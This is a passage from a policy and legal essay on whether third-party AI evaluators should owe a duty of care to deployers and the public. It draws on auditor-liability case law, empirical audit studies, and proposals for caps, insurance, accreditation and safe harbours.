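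An evaluator can also reduce its legal risk without improving its tests. It could show its reports only to the developer, or write that the model "may not stop in all circumstances", from which a warehouse manager would learn almost nothing. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. An evaluator that publishes voluntarily is even freer than a developer to stop investigating.

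Higher fees could also reduce the amount of evaluation. According to Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, demand for independent checks already falls short of their value. Shore argues that wider liability would not lead to fewer audits of company accounts, but the law requires many of those audits. Outside Illinois, a frontier developer that finds evaluation too expensive can usually do without it.

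### The developer's choice of evaluator

The best argument for wider liability is that the developer has too much influence over the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues recall that Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25m for auditing and $27m for consulting. An auditor with that much to lose has reason to avoid upsetting its client.

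An AI evaluator that charges nothing can still depend on a developer, because it needs access to the next model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who can examine their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing access or receiving legal threats. A rival evaluator may therefore be unable to check a suspicious result.

A developer that dislikes a harsh report can choose another evaluator next year, but readers misled by a generous report have no similar power. If those readers could sue, the evaluator would have a reason to resist pressure from the developer.

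Reputation might also give an evaluator a reason to be careful. Brundage and colleagues think that an auditor's reputation depends almost entirely on the quality and integrity of its work. But reputation deters carelessness only when people discover it. In the invented example, nobody would have learned that the staff had tested the wrong version if the model had never failed in use. Someone also has to know enough to tell good work from bad. *Audit Cards* (2025) reports interviews with ten experts from companies, non-profits and government bodies, several of whom said that people judge evaluators mainly through informal impressions.

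These arguments support a duty to deployers more strongly than a duty to investors. A fund can own shares in 500 companies and absorb a loss on one of them, whereas a delivery company usually runs a single stock-control system.

### Academic criticism of Caparo

Foster (2024), in *Legal evolution in the financial realm*, argues that English auditors should owe a duty to investors who rely on audited accounts. Foster imagines a hotel group that borrows from investors using accounts that greatly overstate its assets. The auditors miss the errors, the group fails and the investors lose everything. Under *Caparo*, the investors would probably have no claim against the auditors, even though investors can be expected to read a company's accounts.

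Foster is right that the rule can leave such people without a remedy, but the comparison with America is weak. Foster treats *Ultramares* as the decision that allowed third parties to sue auditors, although Cardozo rejected the negligence claim in that case and New York still has one of the strictest rules. Foster also suggests that investors' stronger rights probably explain why America attracts more foreign investment than Britain, but many other things could explain that, including the size of the American economy.

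Shore argues more convincingly that judges have misunderstood what auditors do for the economy. On this view, audits exist to give lenders and investors some assurance about accounts that managers have prepared, so auditors should be liable to anyone who reasonably relies on their audits. This argument applies well to an evaluator that says it publishes for the public's benefit, but it does not solve the problem of scale.

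### Does liability improve audits?

Researchers have tested whether the threat of lawsuits changes how auditors behave. One common measure is how often auditors warn that a struggling company may not survive the coming year.

*State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) found that auditors were more likely to warn that a company might fail in states that exposed auditors to greater liability. *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act* (Geiger and Raghunandan, 2001) studied companies that went bankrupt before and after a 1995 federal act made it harder for investors to sue. Under the act, defendants who had not knowingly broken the law usually had to pay only their own share of the damages. Auditors were less likely to have warned about the bankruptcies that came after it.

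A nervous auditor may give warnings to healthy companies too, so more warnings do not always mean better audits. The second study partly avoids this problem because all the companies in it failed, though other changes in the 1990s may have affected the result.

Lennox and Li (2012) found no evidence that audit quality fell when British audit firms became limited liability partnerships, which protect partners' personal assets from claims over their colleagues' mistakes. The firms themselves remained liable, so the study provides little evidence about the effect of removing liability altogether.

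Together, the studies suggest that liability has some effect on what auditors report. But they are a poor guide to how a small non-profit evaluator would react, because it has no captive market and could stop publishing.

### Judging an evaluator's care

In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), an English judge told a jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. Courts have since applied this test to many other professions. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement on AI harms leaves the Bolam test in place for clinical negligence, according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, reports that the taskforce expects ideas of reasonable skill and care to change as professionals use AI.

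AI evaluators have fewer accepted practices to point to. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. The organisation also complained in *Assessing AI* (2025) that people use words such as "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. A judge would therefore have to establish what the evaluator had agreed to do before deciding whether it had done so carefully.

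Courts have dealt with negligence in new kinds of work before. In 1969 a television mast more than 1,250 feet high collapsed at Emley Moor in Yorkshire. Its design went beyond what engineers understood at the time, but in *Independent Broadcasting Authority v EMI Electronics* (1980) Lord Edmund-Davies said that "the law requires even pioneers to be prudent", and the House of Lords held the designers negligent because they had not properly considered the effects of ice.

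When practitioners disagree, a judge can look elsewhere for guidance. In *O'Hare v Coutts* (2016), a couple sued a private bank over its investment advice and lost. The judge found little agreement among advisers about how to explain risk to clients, so he relied on the regulator's rules instead of the *Bolam* test.

### What the existing standards supply

AI evaluators have the beginnings of such rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR and other evaluators founded in December 2025, has published a standard called AEF-1. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, the standard covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of its work and any limits on its access or on what it may publish. It also requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and forbids pay that depends on the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, has also described how its members use outside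 assessors, though developers have an interest in keeping the requirements light.

These documents would help a court decide whether an evaluator was independent and open about its limits, but would be less helpful in deciding whether it ran enough tests. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI.

Shore's account of financial auditing shows what is missing. Auditors can estimate the chance of approving accounts that contain a serious error by multiplying three probabilities:

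audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that an error would arise if the company had no controls, control risk is the chance that its controls would miss the error, and detection risk is the chance that the audit would miss it too. If these risks are 100%, 40% and 10%, the audit risk is their product, 4%. The auditor can reduce only the detection risk, by doing more checks.

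An evaluator can calculate its own detection risk for a simple fault. For the model that ignored one stop command in every 1,000, a test of 500 commands leaves a detection risk of 61%, and the evaluator would need about 2,300 commands to reduce that to 10%. But no standard specifies 10%, or which faults the evaluator should look for.

Shore explains that American courts almost always accept professional auditing standards as evidence of proper care, and some treat them as the definition of it. English law does not let a profession set its own standard too low. In *Edward Wong Finance v Johnson Stokes & Master* (1984), Hong Kong solicitors handed over a lender's money in exchange for another solicitor's promise, as most of their colleagues would have done. The other solicitor disappeared with the money. The Privy Council held the lender's solicitors negligent because the risk was foreseeable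 and easy to avoid.

Unsettled methods therefore give courts reason to be cautious about finding a breach, but they are a poor reason to refuse to recognise any duty. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should check that the system they test matches the one in use, so the staff in the invented example would fall short even of standards proposed by people in their own field. However, an evaluator with a good defence might still spend more than its £300,000 fee on lawyers and expert witnesses before winning.

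### The alternatives compared

| Measure | Who pays? | Whom does it protect? |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on liability | The evaluator up to the cap, and claimants for the rest | Mainly the evaluator |
| Proportionate liability | Each defendant for its own share, and claimants for any share that an insolvent defendant cannot pay | The defendants who can still pay |
| Compulsory insurance | The evaluator, and its clients through higher fees | People who already have a right to sue |
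| Licensing and oversight | Developers or taxpayers | The public, by preventing mistakes |
| Safe harbour | Claimants, if it blocks their claims | Evaluators and independent researchers |

None of these measures would give Caparo a claim by itself. They change how much a defendant pays, whether it can pay or how well it does its work, while *Caparo* determines who can sue. A legislature could still combine them with a wider duty, for example by letting deployers sue over certificates and capping what the certifier owes.

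### Caps and shares of the blame

Germany already caps auditors' liability for simple negligence in the audit of a listed company at €16m. A cap makes insurance easier to buy, but it can leave claimants with very little when there are many of them. If the cap was ten times an evaluator's fee of £300,000, 100 deployers who each lost £3m would share £3m and recover £30,000 each, or 1% of their losses.

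The main complaint behind proposals for proportionate liability, which ACCA's *Auditor liability* discusses, is that an auditor may have to pay for other people's wrongs. In Foster's hotel example, auditors who are 10% responsible for a £10m loss are liable for all of it. Under proportionate liability, they would owe £1m, and the investors would bear the other £9m if nobody else could pay.

That may be tolerable for a fund that chose to take an investment risk, but it would be much harsher on the bystander with the broken leg, who did not choose any risk. Australian states generally make a sensible distinction by applying proportionate liability to financial loss and property damage caused by carelessness, but not to personal injury.

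### Insurance that may be hard to buy

Compulsory insurance would help most when an evaluator has few assets, as many non-profits do. But Ross (2026) reports that traditional insurers are becoming less willing to cover AI risks, though a start-up with support from Lloyd's of London is trying to fill the gap. The law firm Fenwick reports that some insurers are refusing AI risks, raising premiums or excluding claims about AI outputs and system behaviour. An evaluator could therefore find that its professional policy excludes the claim it most needs covered.

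Insurers also lack the data to set accurate prices. A speaker at an event described by techUK (2026) pointed out that even 15 to 20 years of cyberattack records have limited value for predicting the next attack. If the law required every evaluator to have insurance that nobody would sell, the smallest evaluators would have to close. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly which AI exclusions insurers may use. They also suggest that insurance suits everyday business risks better than the deeply uncertain dangers of developing frontier models.

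They also raise the possibility that insurers could pay for audits. An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it wants an accurate report more than a favourable one. The evaluator would also know which insurer was going to read the report, so the insurer would have a much better claim than Caparo had if the report were careless.

### An auditor of the auditors

Brundage and colleagues emphasise oversight more than lawsuits. They want an accreditation scheme for auditors, and a supervisory non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The body would set standards, withdraw accreditation and fine auditors for serious violations. It could also have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This would address one of the main arguments for liability, that readers cannot check the work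 themselves.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, proposing a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. An assigned auditor would have less reason to please the developer, but a developer that expected a bad report could decline to join. Desai also wants assessors to face independent quality reviews and disclose business relationships before they start work.

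Oversight only partly solves the problem. California's new registry can remove an auditor, but removal does not compensate a deployer for its losses. Brundage and colleagues admit that inspections of financial auditors have repeatedly found superficial box-ticking. Capacity is also a problem. Speakers at Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* described AI assurance as dramatically under-resourced, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that no institution has yet evaluated frontier models at scale.

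The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the report, has since argued that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). These warnings concern what audits cover and whether companies act on them, and they do not settle who should be able to sue when an evaluator does careless work.

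### Safe harbours and the liability gap

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal action if they meet certain conditions. In AI policy, the term covers two different kinds of protection.

One kind of legal protection shields researchers from the companies they study. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. A developer can solve much of this problem itself by promising not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts when they test its models in good faith. That promise would not affect any claim that an investor, a deployer or an injured bystander might have against the researchers.

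The other kind of safe harbour would protect evaluators from claims by people who suffer losses after a careless report. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards*, a US government document, recognises that a safe harbour could protect either a researcher or a company that builds or uses AI. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, offers developers "legal clarity" in return for opting in. If a law protected both the developer for passing an audit and the evaluator for carrying it out, the bystander might be able to sue only the delivery company.

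Brundage and colleagues call this a "liability gap" and want to avoid it. They would protect only auditors who follow established best practice, and a court could decide afterwards whether an auditor had done so. But their only example of a threatening lawsuit is one brought by a developer whose share price falls after a critical report. Their recommendation on safe harbours does not cover whether investors or deployers should have a claim against a careless auditor, or how courts should treat claims for physical injury.

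Elsewhere, they write that auditors should frame their duties "not only to clients, but centrally to AI users and the broader public". They mean this as a professional ethic, but if evaluators adopted it, a claimant's lawyer would certainly quote it to help show that the work was meant to benefit outsiders. An English court would still ask which outsiders the work was meant for and which decision it was meant to inform.
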